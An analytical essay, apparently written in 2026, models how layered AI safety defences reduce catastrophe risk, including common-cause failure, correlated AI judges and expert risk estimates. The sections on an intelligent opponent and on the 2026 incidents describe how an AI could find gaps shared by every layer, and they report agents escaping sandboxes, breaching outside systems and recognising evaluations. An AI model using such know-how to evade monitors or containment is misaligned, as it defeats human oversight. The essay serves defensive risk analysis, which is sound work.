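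If defenders detect at a constant rate and every defence takes the same time to overcome, the chance that an attacker gets through n defences undetected is e^(-rn), where r is the expected number of detections in the time it takes to overcome one defence. With r = 1 and three defences, the chance is 5 percent. If the attacker becomes twice as fast but the detection rate stays the same, r falls to 0.5 and the chance rises to 22 percent. This is a serious concern when humans review fast AI systems, although Lohn notes that defenders can slow risky actions, for instance by requiring approval first.

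Lohn also considers attackers that learn, so a defence stays broken once they have beaten it. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. An attacker needs about 20 attempts on average to break each defence, and each attempt carries a 5 percent chance of detection. He puts the chance of at least one complete breach below 5 percent.

That figure appears far too low. The formula behind it uses the average number of attempts needed to break a defence, but some attackers get lucky and succeed early, before detection becomes likely. When this variation is included, about 51 percent of attackers get past each defence undetected, compared with the 38 percent that the formula implies. Over 15 defences, the difference compounds to a factor of about 100, and the chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through is about 99 percent. Lohn's qualitative point still holds, since a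 few more defences would bring that chance down again. But an analyst should use the chances of success and detection at each attempt, as in the table, rather than the average time to a breach.

### From probabilities back to m

These results are probabilities, whereas a hazard model needs m. If P0 is the probability of catastrophe without the safeguards and P1 the probability with them, over the same period:

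m = ln(1 - P1) / ln(1 - P0)

In the example of 100 attempts, withdrawal after half of them lowers the probability from 55 percent to 1.6 percent, so m is about 0.02.

If a layer stops 80 percent of attempts, the fraction of the hazard that remains, m, depends on how the danger arises. If there are many attempts, each with a small chance of success, the layer removes 80 percent of the hazard and m is 0.2. If there is one decisive attempt, the layer cuts its probability of success by 80 percent. A starting probability of 75 percent then falls to 15 percent, and m is about 0.12. The analyst has to say which case the model describes.

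### Step 3: count the coverage

The safeguards discussed so far protect against one developer's own systems. They have no effect on a developer that does not use them, or on a thief who runs a stolen model without them. They also do not prevent a gradual loss of human influence, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI systems that break no rule. OscarD points out that separate threats may each need their own layers.

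Cumulative hazards on separate routes add up, so the overall m is the average of each route's m, weighted by that route's share of the original hazard. The shares in this table are invented.

| Route to catastrophe | Share of hazard | m on this route | Hazard left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems under the developer's safeguards | 60% | 0.1 | 6% |
| Other developers' systems | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Stolen models | 10% | 1 | 10% |
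| Gradual loss of influence | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 46% |

The safeguards remove 90 percent of the hazard on routes that carry 60 percent of the total, so they remove 54 percent overall and leave m = 0.46. This lowers a starting probability of 75 percent to about 47 percent. Perfect safeguards on the same routes would lower it only to about 43 percent. Extending the existing safeguards, with the same effect, to routes that carry another 20 percent of the hazard would lower it to about 32 percent. Beyond a certain point, covering more routes therefore reduces the probability more than strengthening the safeguards further.

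The shares must refer to the same danger as the starting probability. If that probability excludes power that people give up voluntarily, as Carlsmith's definition does, much of the last route does not belong in the table.

Any list of routes will be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. They add that loss of control is especially hard to map because it has no historical precedent. The standard practice is to add a "leak" term for causes outside the model, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that safety cases may also leave out important threats, and suggests having outside experts prepare opposing cases for how the system could be dangerous.

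When the total risk comes from a separate source, as the 75 percent does, omitting a route leaves the starting risk unchanged but inflates the shares of the listed routes, which exaggerates how much the safeguards achieve. Adding a row for unlisted routes, with m = 1, is a crude fix but better than leaving them out.

Blocked attempts may also move to other routes. Jackson and colleagues note that attackers change tactics as defences change, while most risk models describe a single moment. If a third of the hazard removed by the safeguards in the table reappeared on the other routes, m would be 0.64 and the probability would be about 59 percent.

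### Layers and chains of conditions

Multiplying probabilities lowers the estimated risk when defences are layered, because a single success is enough to prevent harm. It also lowers the estimated chance of success for any plan that needs every step to succeed. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a 2026 essay, criticises Google's April 2025 safety plan on these grounds, though it considers the plan the best from any frontier company. The essay identifies eight conditions that the plan relies on and says the plan fails if any one of them is false. They include capabilities advancing without unexpectedly large jumps, tests being able to bring out dangerous abilities, and Google devoting enough computing power to alignment research when more profitable uses are available.

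If eight independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 43 percent. If eight independent layers each have only a 10 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them stops it is higher, at 57 percent.

The essay therefore recommends plans with several actions that rest on different conditions, so that if one action's condition is false, another can still work. Counting conditions is only a rough guide, according to a footnote, because a chain's chances depend on the probability that all its conditions hold together. If conditions tend to hold or fail together, a chain is more likely to succeed, but a set of layers is less reliable because the layers are more likely to fail at the same time.

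The claim that one false condition defeats the whole plan is too strong for a graded model. The essay cites Google's two lines of defence, alignment and then control, as an example of breadth. If tests failed to reveal a dangerous ability, Google might deploy a system with weaker safeguards than it needed. The hazard would rise, but monitoring and access limits would still reduce it. An analyst can treat most false conditions as raising m, and count only those that would disable every layer as outright failure.

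Most layers also depend on several steps that must all work. A monitor protects people only if it records the action, recognises the danger and raises an alert, and if someone then reads the alert and stops the system in time. If each of these five steps works 95 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, the layer fails about 23 percent of the time. Someone who tested only whether the monitor recognises danger would put the layer's failure rate at 5 percent. For three such layers, they would estimate that about one attempt in 8,000 gets through, when the true figure is about one in 86.

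## Correcting for layers that fail together

Multiplying failure rates assumes that layers fail independently, and this is the assumption most likely to make layered defences look too good. Suppose an analyst believes that each of three layers fails 20 percent of the time, and so estimates a 0.8 percent chance that all three fail. If the true rate for each layer is 25 percent, the chance is 1.6 percent, about double the estimate. If the 20 percent rate is right but the layers always fail on the same occasions, the chance is 20 percent, or 25 times the estimate. A mistaken assumption of independence is also harder to notice, because a developer can test each layer separately and measure its failure rate correctly without learning whether the failures coincide.

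Layers of defence often fail together, because safeguards with the same purpose tend to fail on the same difficult cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI models to write, defend and test software, describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson on programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the difficult parts of a problem. Programs written by AI models also tend to fail together. In a preprint that the paper cites, Nogueira and colleagues compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

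### Seven alignment techniques and their shared failures

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai ask which failures coincide in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 preprint that appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes affect only one narrow family of techniques. Dung and Mai concentrate on seven that could affect very different techniques, since these are the most likely to cause joint failure:

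- **Safety tax:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the costs of safety, such as weaker performance.
- **Capability jump:** AI becomes extremely capable, or advances very fast or in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** systems learn early in their development to pretend that they share human aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat safeguards in which one system checks another.
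- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a system behaves well in alignment training but dangerously in new situations.

The table gives their verdict on each of the seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Prone to |
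|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | All except safety tax and collusion |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers against written principles | All except safety tax |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | All except safety tax |
| AI debate | Two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except early deception; safety tax unclear |
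| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own | Safety tax; capability jump and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one | Safety tax, bad generalisation |

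Dung and Mai ran no experiments. They judged all 49 verdicts from the literature and from how each technique works. For example, they reason that collusion between AI systems cannot undermine human feedback, because people give the ratings, but that a model giving AI feedback could collude with the model it rates. They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and do not claim that either list is complete.

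AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap the most, with six shared failure modes. Human feedback shares five of them. According to Dung and Mai, the three techniques overlap because they all adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities and need evaluation to be easier than the task itself. By contrast, representation engineering and Scientist AI have no failure mode in common. Debate and representation engineering share only bad generalisation, which affects six of the seven techniques.

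The paper's text is less favourable to two techniques than its summary table is. It says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and it counts capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI. Going by the text, iterated amplification has four failure modes, twice as many as representation engineering, and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest.

Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the three techniques with the greatest overlap is highly risky, and that the danger of an AI catastrophe may be much greater than it seems. They give no probability. Dung told the online magazine Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth requires in AI.

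Dung and Mai recommend that research funders often favour a technique with unusual failure modes over a more reliable one that fails together with the rest. They suggest public money for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to accept the safety tax, and they consider Scientist AI the more tractable of the two. Frontier companies could study how to combine debate with representation engineering, although it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. Dung and Mai also consider generalisation from alignment training one of the most pressing research areas.

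An analyst cannot turn the table directly into a correlation. Two techniques that share six rare conditions may be safer together than two that share one common condition. Even when a shared condition occurs, one of the techniques may still work. The analyst would also need the probability of each condition and the chance that all the techniques fail if it occurs, and the paper estimates neither.

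### From alignment techniques to monitors

Dung and Mai set aside monitoring and control, so applying their result to monitoring and containment is an inference. They consider such measures promising additions to a layered defence because these measures differ so much from the seven techniques.

Some of the seven conditions probably matter for control. Collusion could defeat a monitor that is an AI model. If evaluation is hard, human reviewers and automated monitors will both struggle. A developer that will not pay for safety may weaken all its layers at once. Early deception matters less, because control measures are designed on the assumption that a system may be deceptive. Bad generalisation matters little for a block on network access, which works the same way whatever the system learned in training.

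Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failure in automated checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, a type of safeguard much closer to control. Yang tested a layer of 174 fixed rules and four AI judges on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two judges from the same vendor each missed 10.5 percent of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 percent of cases, but both missed it in 5.2 percent, or 29 actions.

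A third judge from that vendor caught only 3 of the 29. Its own miss rate was 17 percent, so it would have caught about 24 if its errors had been independent. The fixed rules then caught 22 of the remaining 26, although alone they missed 13.4 percent of all the actions, more than either of the first two judges. These counts treat an action that a check refers to a human as caught, but counting it as missed gives nearly the same pattern.

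The rules helped because, unlike the judges, they match patterns in the text of an action and don't use any model's output. Changing the vendor helped much less. A judge from another vendor, for which Yang had reliable records, failed together with the original judges about as often as those judges failed with one another.

A layer needs to be effective as well as different in mechanism from the others. The rules missed 53 percent of the cases in one group that they did not cover well. Yang also warns that the tests detected no dependence between rules and judges but did not establish that they are independent.

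### The common-cause calculation

Reliability engineers model shared failures with a separate term. In the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, beta is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other components. Yang describes this model as the standard treatment of common-cause failure.

Let p be each layer's overall failure rate and c the chance of a condition that defeats every layer. Beta is then c/p. When the condition is absent, each layer fails independently with probability q, and the chance that all N layers fail is:

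q = (p - c) / (1 - c)

joint failure = c + (1 - c) × q^N

If three layers each still fail 20 percent of the time, but 5 percentage points of that come from the shared condition, then beta is 0.25 and q is 0.158. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³, or 5.4 percent, compared with 0.8 percent under independence. (Textbooks often use the approximation βp + ((1 - β)p)^N, which gives 5.3 percent.) The table repeats the calculation for other illustrative values.

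| Layers, each failing 20% of the time | No shared condition | Shared condition 1% | Shared condition 5% | Shared condition 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 10.0% |

If the shared condition has a 5 percent chance of occurring, a fourth layer lowers joint failure only from 5.4 percent to 5.1 percent, and no number of further layers can bring it below 5 percent. Halving that chance, with q unchanged, would lower the joint failure of the three existing layers to 2.9 percent. When the shared condition accounts for most of the joint failure, money spent on finding and removing shared weaknesses therefore reduces risk more than money spent on another layer of the same kind.

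Yang's results suggest that 5 percent is a reasonable figure, at least for similar AI judges. Fitting the model to the two judges from one vendor gives a shared condition of about 4.8 percent and a beta of 0.46. Adding the third judge brought the joint miss rate to 4.6 percent, close to the fitted floor. The shared condition may be a defect the judges have in common, or some actions may be hard for anyone to judge. Yang attributes between 32 and 62 percent of the excess joint failures to shared difficulty, depending on the method, and concludes that the proportion cannot be determined from the data.

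Yang also has a way to express joint failure as a number of layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint failure rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual failure rates. The two judges count as 1.3 layers. In the invented example, the three layers with a 5 percent shared condition count as 1.8, and adding the fourth raises this only to 1.9. The measure quickly shows how much of a long list of safeguards is repetition. It does not account for how good each layer is, so an analyst still needs the joint failure rate.

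### Repeated attempts and the hazard

If a system can try many times, the analyst must decide whether to draw the shared condition once for all attempts or separately for each one. A blind spot in every monitor may last for months, while a brief outage that disables several layers may affect one attempt and not the next. The table extends the earlier illustrations of repeated attempts to three layers with a 5 percent chance of the shared condition, on the assumption that a lasting condition also prevents detection.

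| Shared condition | 100 attempts, no withdrawal | Half of attempts end in withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 1.6% |
| Lasts throughout | 36% | 5.7% |
| Arises afresh each time | 99.6% | 9.7% |

The 36 percent is below the figure for independent layers because each layer's overall failure rate is still 20 percent. Some of those failures now fall in the 5 percent of cases where the defences are useless, so the layers must perform better in the other 95 percent. Withdrawal reverses the comparison, and a lasting shared condition then more than triples the risk. This is because withdrawal removes most of the danger from repeated attempts but does nothing when the shared condition has also disabled detection.

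In a hazard model, the analyst also needs to average the probabilities of catastrophe across the possible values of m, rather than average m first. Suppose that defences normally leave a fraction m = 0.1 of the hazard, but that there is a 5 percent chance of a lasting condition that makes them useless (m = 1). If the probability of catastrophe without defences is 75 percent, it is 13 percent when the defences work and still 75 percent when they do not, for a weighted average of 16 percent. Averaging m first gives 0.145 and a probability of 18 percent, because it treats the defences as moderately weak in every case instead of as good defences that occasionally fail completely.

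### An intelligent opponent

The calculations so far treat shared failures as chance events. A commenter on Foom's article about Dung and Mai's work objected that correlations between failure modes do not matter against an intelligent adversary, because it can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The commenter thought that AI safety should learn only from fields that face such an adversary, and the article's writer accepted the criticism.

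If a system might try to escape control in 1,000 kinds of situation, and three independent layers all fail in 8 of them, the chance of joint failure in a situation that arises at random is 0.8 percent. An opponent that knows these 8 situations can choose one and succeed every time. The layers are statistically independent in both cases, so measuring their correlation would not reveal the difference. A fourth independent layer would leave one or two such situations, which is still enough for the opponent to succeed.

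Yang has the same reservation about the results for rules and judges. People wrote the test actions in advance or used an AI model to construct them, and nobody adapted them to get past the checks. A good score on such a test does not show that the checks would stop an attacker who aims at the cases every layer misses.

The objection is a little unfair to Dung and Mai, since two of their seven failure modes, early deception and collusion, concern AI systems that work against their safeguards. But it does mean that accident statistics can't simply be applied to deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. The rate at which layers fail together in random cases is better treated as a minimum for the rate under deliberate attempts than as an estimate of it.

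The usual reply is that the opponent does not know where the gaps are and risks exposure whenever it looks for them. In the example, a system without this knowledge succeeds in 0.8 percent of attempts. If half of all attempts lead to the system's withdrawal, its eventual chance of success is 1.6 percent, the same as for opponents that choose at random. If it could narrow the search to 50 situations that include all eight gaps, it would succeed in 16 percent of attempts, and its eventual chance would be 24 percent. Even partial knowledge is therefore very valuable to an opponent, and keeping defences secret has a measurable benefit.

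The reply is convincing when the system cannot inspect the defences against it or practise on copies of them, and when its failed attempts leave traces that developers recognise and act on. Strict access limits make these conditions more likely, as does changing safeguards often or keeping their details out of the system's training data.

This reply is much less convincing when a system helps to build or maintain its own safeguards, when many copies can share what they learn, or when a failed attempt looks like an ordinary mistake. A highly capable system might also work out the likely defences without making an attempt that a monitor could see. In these cases the objection largely holds, and the analyst should base c on the chance that the opponent finds a gap common to all the layers, even if the layers very rarely fail together in ordinary use.

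Most real cases will lie between these extremes. An analyst can use two values of c, one for accidents and one for deliberate attempts, and raise the second as the system gains access to information about the defences against it. There is little evidence for choosing the second value, but stating it openly is still better than using a measured accident rate in its place.

### What an analyst should ask for

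*Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, distinguishes several sources of joint failure. Components may depend on the same service (such as a power supply), share a location, or have characteristics in common. Each source has a counterpart in AI control. Two monitors may need the same logging service, run on the same compromised network, or use versions of the same model.

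An analyst should therefore ask how the mechanisms differ. A fixed restriction and an AI judge are more likely to fail separately than two AI judges are. Different vendor names are weak evidence that two mechanisms differ. The guide also gives a reason not to add many similar layers. Extra pressure-relief valves make it more likely that one will open when it should not. Extra monitors likewise produce more false alarms, which reviewers may learn to ignore.

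Layers can also fail together because of how they are operated. If one team can switch off every safeguard, or one configuration error can disable them all, treating them as separate layers means little. The analyst should find out who can change each layer, whose approval they need, and whether the same deadline or budget cut would affect every layer.

Layers should also draw on different sources of information. A monitor and a human reviewer who read the same activity log will both miss whatever the log omits. A reviewer with an independent record of the system's effects might notice what the monitor missed.

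The developer should also report how often the layers fail together on the test cases, because this cannot be calculated from their separate failure rates. The number of cases still limits how low a floor the evidence can support. In one of Yang's three collections, none of the 129 dangerous actions got past both layers of any rule-and-judge pair. With 95 percent confidence, that rules out only joint failure rates above about 2.3 percent. To support a floor of 0.1 percent, a developer would need about 3,000 cases without a joint failure, and the result would still apply only to cases like those tested.

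ONR states that extra redundancy cannot raise a reliability claim indefinitely, and expects a justified "common cause cut-off", the lowest probability of joint failure that operators may claim. A safety case or race model that relies on layered defences should also give a numerical floor and justify it. If the developer cannot give one, the analyst can show the results for floors of 1, 5 and 10 percent. For the three layers above, raising the floor from 1 to 10 percent increases the chance of joint failure from 1.7 to 10.1 percent.

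## Putting numbers on real defences

Nobody can measure the remaining fraction m directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened and nobody could repeat one with different defences. Analysts have to infer m from expert judgements about the total risk, from incidents in which safeguards failed or were missing, and from tests. Each of these concerns something slightly different from m, and the difference is often large enough to change the result.

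### Expert judgements

The 75 percent starting probability in the earlier examples comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation from August 2026. In its worked example, outside assessors estimate that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, with a government cap on each company's risk, the chance falls to about 40 percent while the US stays ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and it gives the numbers only "for the sake of example".

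A fall from 75 to 40 percent is a cut of just under half, but the hazard H falls by 63 percent, from 1.386 to 0.511, which leaves 0.37 of its original value.

Using 0.37 as the value of m for control would be a mistake, because a company under the cap could do more than monitor its systems closely. It could also choose safer and more expensive designs, withdraw a misaligned model, or wait, which gives safety research more time. If the extra research alone halves the hazard, control has to remove only about a quarter of what is left to reach 0.37. If instead the longer takeoff adds a third to the hazard, because dangerous systems stay in use for longer, research and control together have to leave only 0.28 of the increased hazard. The 40 percent judgement is therefore compatible with control providing anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the reduction.

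The example's monthly and total risks agree only if the takeoff lasts about 17 months. The group translates a total risk of 40 percent into an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three frontier companies. Together, the companies add 0.03 a month to H, which reaches 0.511 after about 17 months. But the regime is supposed to lengthen the takeoff, and the group thinks the US could gain about a year by acting alone. Over 30 months, the same monthly risk would produce a total of about 59 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, each company would have to average about 0.6 percent a month.

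Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gives a much wider range. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans that need progressively less political will:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation gives the world about ten years for safety work and a slow takeoff.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures a lead of one to three years.
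- **Plan C:** the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on the problem.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company works with little computing power and little support.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Moving from Plan E to Plan A cuts the hazard by 95 percent, but political will, time and effort all change together. No two plans have the same time and research but different safeguards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of control. Greenblatt has also written that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", which fits his numbers but doesn't show which kind of effort reduces the risk.

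The two figures of 75 percent are probably not independent, so their agreement does little to confirm either one. The AI Futures Project also uses lettered plans in its own risk estimates, which suggests that both figures came out of the same discussions.

Other people start from much lower estimates. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. His lower estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. Extinction is a narrower outcome than loss of control, which people could survive, so his figures cannot replace the 75 percent in a model of takeover. The size of the change is still informative, since it cuts the hazard by 84 to 93 percent. It came from a change of mind, partly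 because current models seem more aligned than he had expected.

| Comparison | Probability | H | Fraction of H left | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, then a safety-case regime | 75% to 40% | 1.386 to 0.511 | 0.37 | Control, research and time |
| Plan E, then Plan A | 75% to 7% | 1.386 to 0.073 | 0.05 | Political will, time and effort |
| Dalrymple's old estimate, then his new one (midpoints) | 45% to 6.5% | 0.598 to 0.067 | 0.11 | His beliefs |

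Disagreement about the starting risk can therefore matter more than disagreement about m. If defences leave 0.37 of the hazard, they lower a starting probability of 75 percent by 35 percentage points, but one of 6.5 percent by only about 4. Analysts should vary the starting risk and m separately.

Estimates also vary because people define the outcome differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, which could cover many outcomes. Even "irreversible takeover" is vague, since the AI Futures Project notes that it could begin when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre, or only once more than a billion people are dead. Someone using the earlier threshold would give a higher probability than someone with the same beliefs about AI using the later one.

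Surveys would not solve the problem as long as researchers ask only about total risk. More answers would show more accurately what people believe about the starting probability, but would give no information about m. Researchers would do better to specify the capability of the AI systems, the state of safety research and the timing, then ask how much more likely a catastrophe becomes if developers switch the safeguards off.

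Respondents would also need to know which safeguards the starting point includes. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports that Anthropic devotes 6 percent of its computing power to safety work. That is close to the 5 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario, so the scenario resembles what at least one company already does.

### The incidents of 2026

Incidents are useful evidence because they involve real safeguards and real AI systems. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after it began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

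The sandbox failed, and OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI describes this coverage as a change, so its earlier monitoring was probably too narrow. OpenAI moved to contain the agents a week after the attack had ended, so containment may have prevented further harm but did not reduce the harm done to Hugging Face.

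In September, another OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions, this time to query a public chatbot, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Containment failed in both cases, but the outcomes differed greatly because the agents did different things once outside. Counting each case as one "containment failure" therefore tells a modeller something about isolation but very little about the chance of catastrophe.

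Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released versions, which is normal in such tests.

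Anthropic found these cases by searching old transcripts. It first searched about 141,000 and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. That search missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August and found a fourth incident, which had happened more than six months earlier, in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

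IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* adds details from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The sessions lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, the model obtained administrator access, changed system settings and accessed a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

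If that is right, the models' limited aims did more to limit the harm than any defence did. This matters for m, which should describe what happens when a system is trying to cause harm. An analyst who treats the modest damage as evidence of good control would be crediting control for harm that alignment prevented. Anthropic's reading of the models' aims is also disputable. It told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

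The four cases do not include an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported from its own cyber testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says it plans to assess the transcripts from that testing too.

Another OpenAI case shows layers working roughly as intended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited number of staff used internally. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, but restricted access kept the failure small enough to correct. OpenAI noticed, paused access, and added new tests and monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

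An analyst has to treat these cases differently. The missing isolation in Anthropic's tests is a gap in coverage, so m is 1 for isolation in those tests, however good Anthropic's sandboxes are elsewhere. In the July break-in, isolation was in place and failed, so the case counts towards a failure rate. Nobody can calculate that rate without knowing how many serious attempts the same isolation stopped.

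The detection times are more directly useful. Suppose a hypothetical system makes one attempt an hour, each with a 0.8 percent chance of success, the figure for three independent layers in the earlier examples. The chance of at least one success is 0.8 percent if the developer halts the system after its first attempt, and 82 percent if it runs for nine days.

OpenAI has since set itself a much shorter limit. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. But the 30 minutes start only when there is an alert, so the limit would not help with a case like the one Anthropic found in January's transcripts, where the delay came before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

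The number of known incidents is also a minimum. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. Its August risk report discloses a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources, according to the table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A company that monitors more will find more incidents, and may look less safe than one that monitors less.

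### What test counts can support

Tests at least have a known number of runs, so we can calculate a rate. Suppose that testers switch the safeguards off and record unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The observed rate is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 percent (by the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions). This estimates how often that system takes such actions in that setting. It doesn't measure how often defences fail, because the safeguards were off.

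To estimate m, the testers would need a second set of runs with the safeguards on. If they did another 122 runs and saw no unsanctioned actions, the best estimate of m would be zero, but the two samples together would rule out only values above roughly 0.35. The defences could therefore still leave a third of the danger. To rule out values above 0.1, the testers would need about 390 runs in each condition, again with no failures while the safeguards were on.

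The general rule for a perfect record is simple. If a defence has not failed in n independent trials, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is:

1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

So 300 trials without a failure support, at best, a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The last column of the table shows why that may not be low enough when a system can try repeatedly.

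| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To keep the last figure at 1 percent, a developer needs about 300 clean trials for each attempt the system might make in use. Withdrawing the system after a detected attempt makes the claim easier to support because it reduces the number of attempts.

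All this assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If testers run each of 30 scenarios ten times and the system behaves the same way every time, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the bound rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent. Incidents often aren't independent either. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in tests built by one outside partner, so they are closer to one mistake with four consequences than to four separate failures. Investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in, but the agents exchanged messages with one another, so they can't be counted as 700 independent failures.

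A test in which every attack fails is also evidence only about opponents like those in the test. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a much better test than a fixed list of old attacks. But if every attempt fails, the result applies only to models of that strength that are really trying, and a later model might succeed.

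Evaluators cannot be sure the models are really trying. In its prospectus, as quoted by Business Today, Anthropic calls models' possible awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a system recognised half of 300 tests and behaved well in those for that reason, only 150 trials would count, and the bound would double to 2 percent. If it recognised all of them, the tests would provide no bound. More trials cannot fix this, because the system could recognise those too.

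Test results don't directly give m in a race model, because testers count unsanctioned actions, and nearly all of these are far less serious than a takeover. A safeguard that stops 90 percent of unsanctioned actions has m = 0.1 for catastrophe only if it works equally well against the rare actions that could cause one. It could easily do worse, since a system that attempts something catastrophic has more reason to plan around the safeguard. It could also do better if catastrophic attempts require many steps and each step gives a monitor another chance to catch them.

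A similar calculation applies in older industries with very strict targets. As the AI Futures Project notes, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to be at most one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft, so engineers have to combine test results with arguments about the design.

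### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Frontier AI developers have begun to borrow the idea from safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

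The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI wants developers to check training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further training. It also recommends using models from the current training run to attack the sandboxes, storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and running a live monitor that can alert a person on call and automatically pause the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a case built on them would provide little evidence about the state hazard of models in use.

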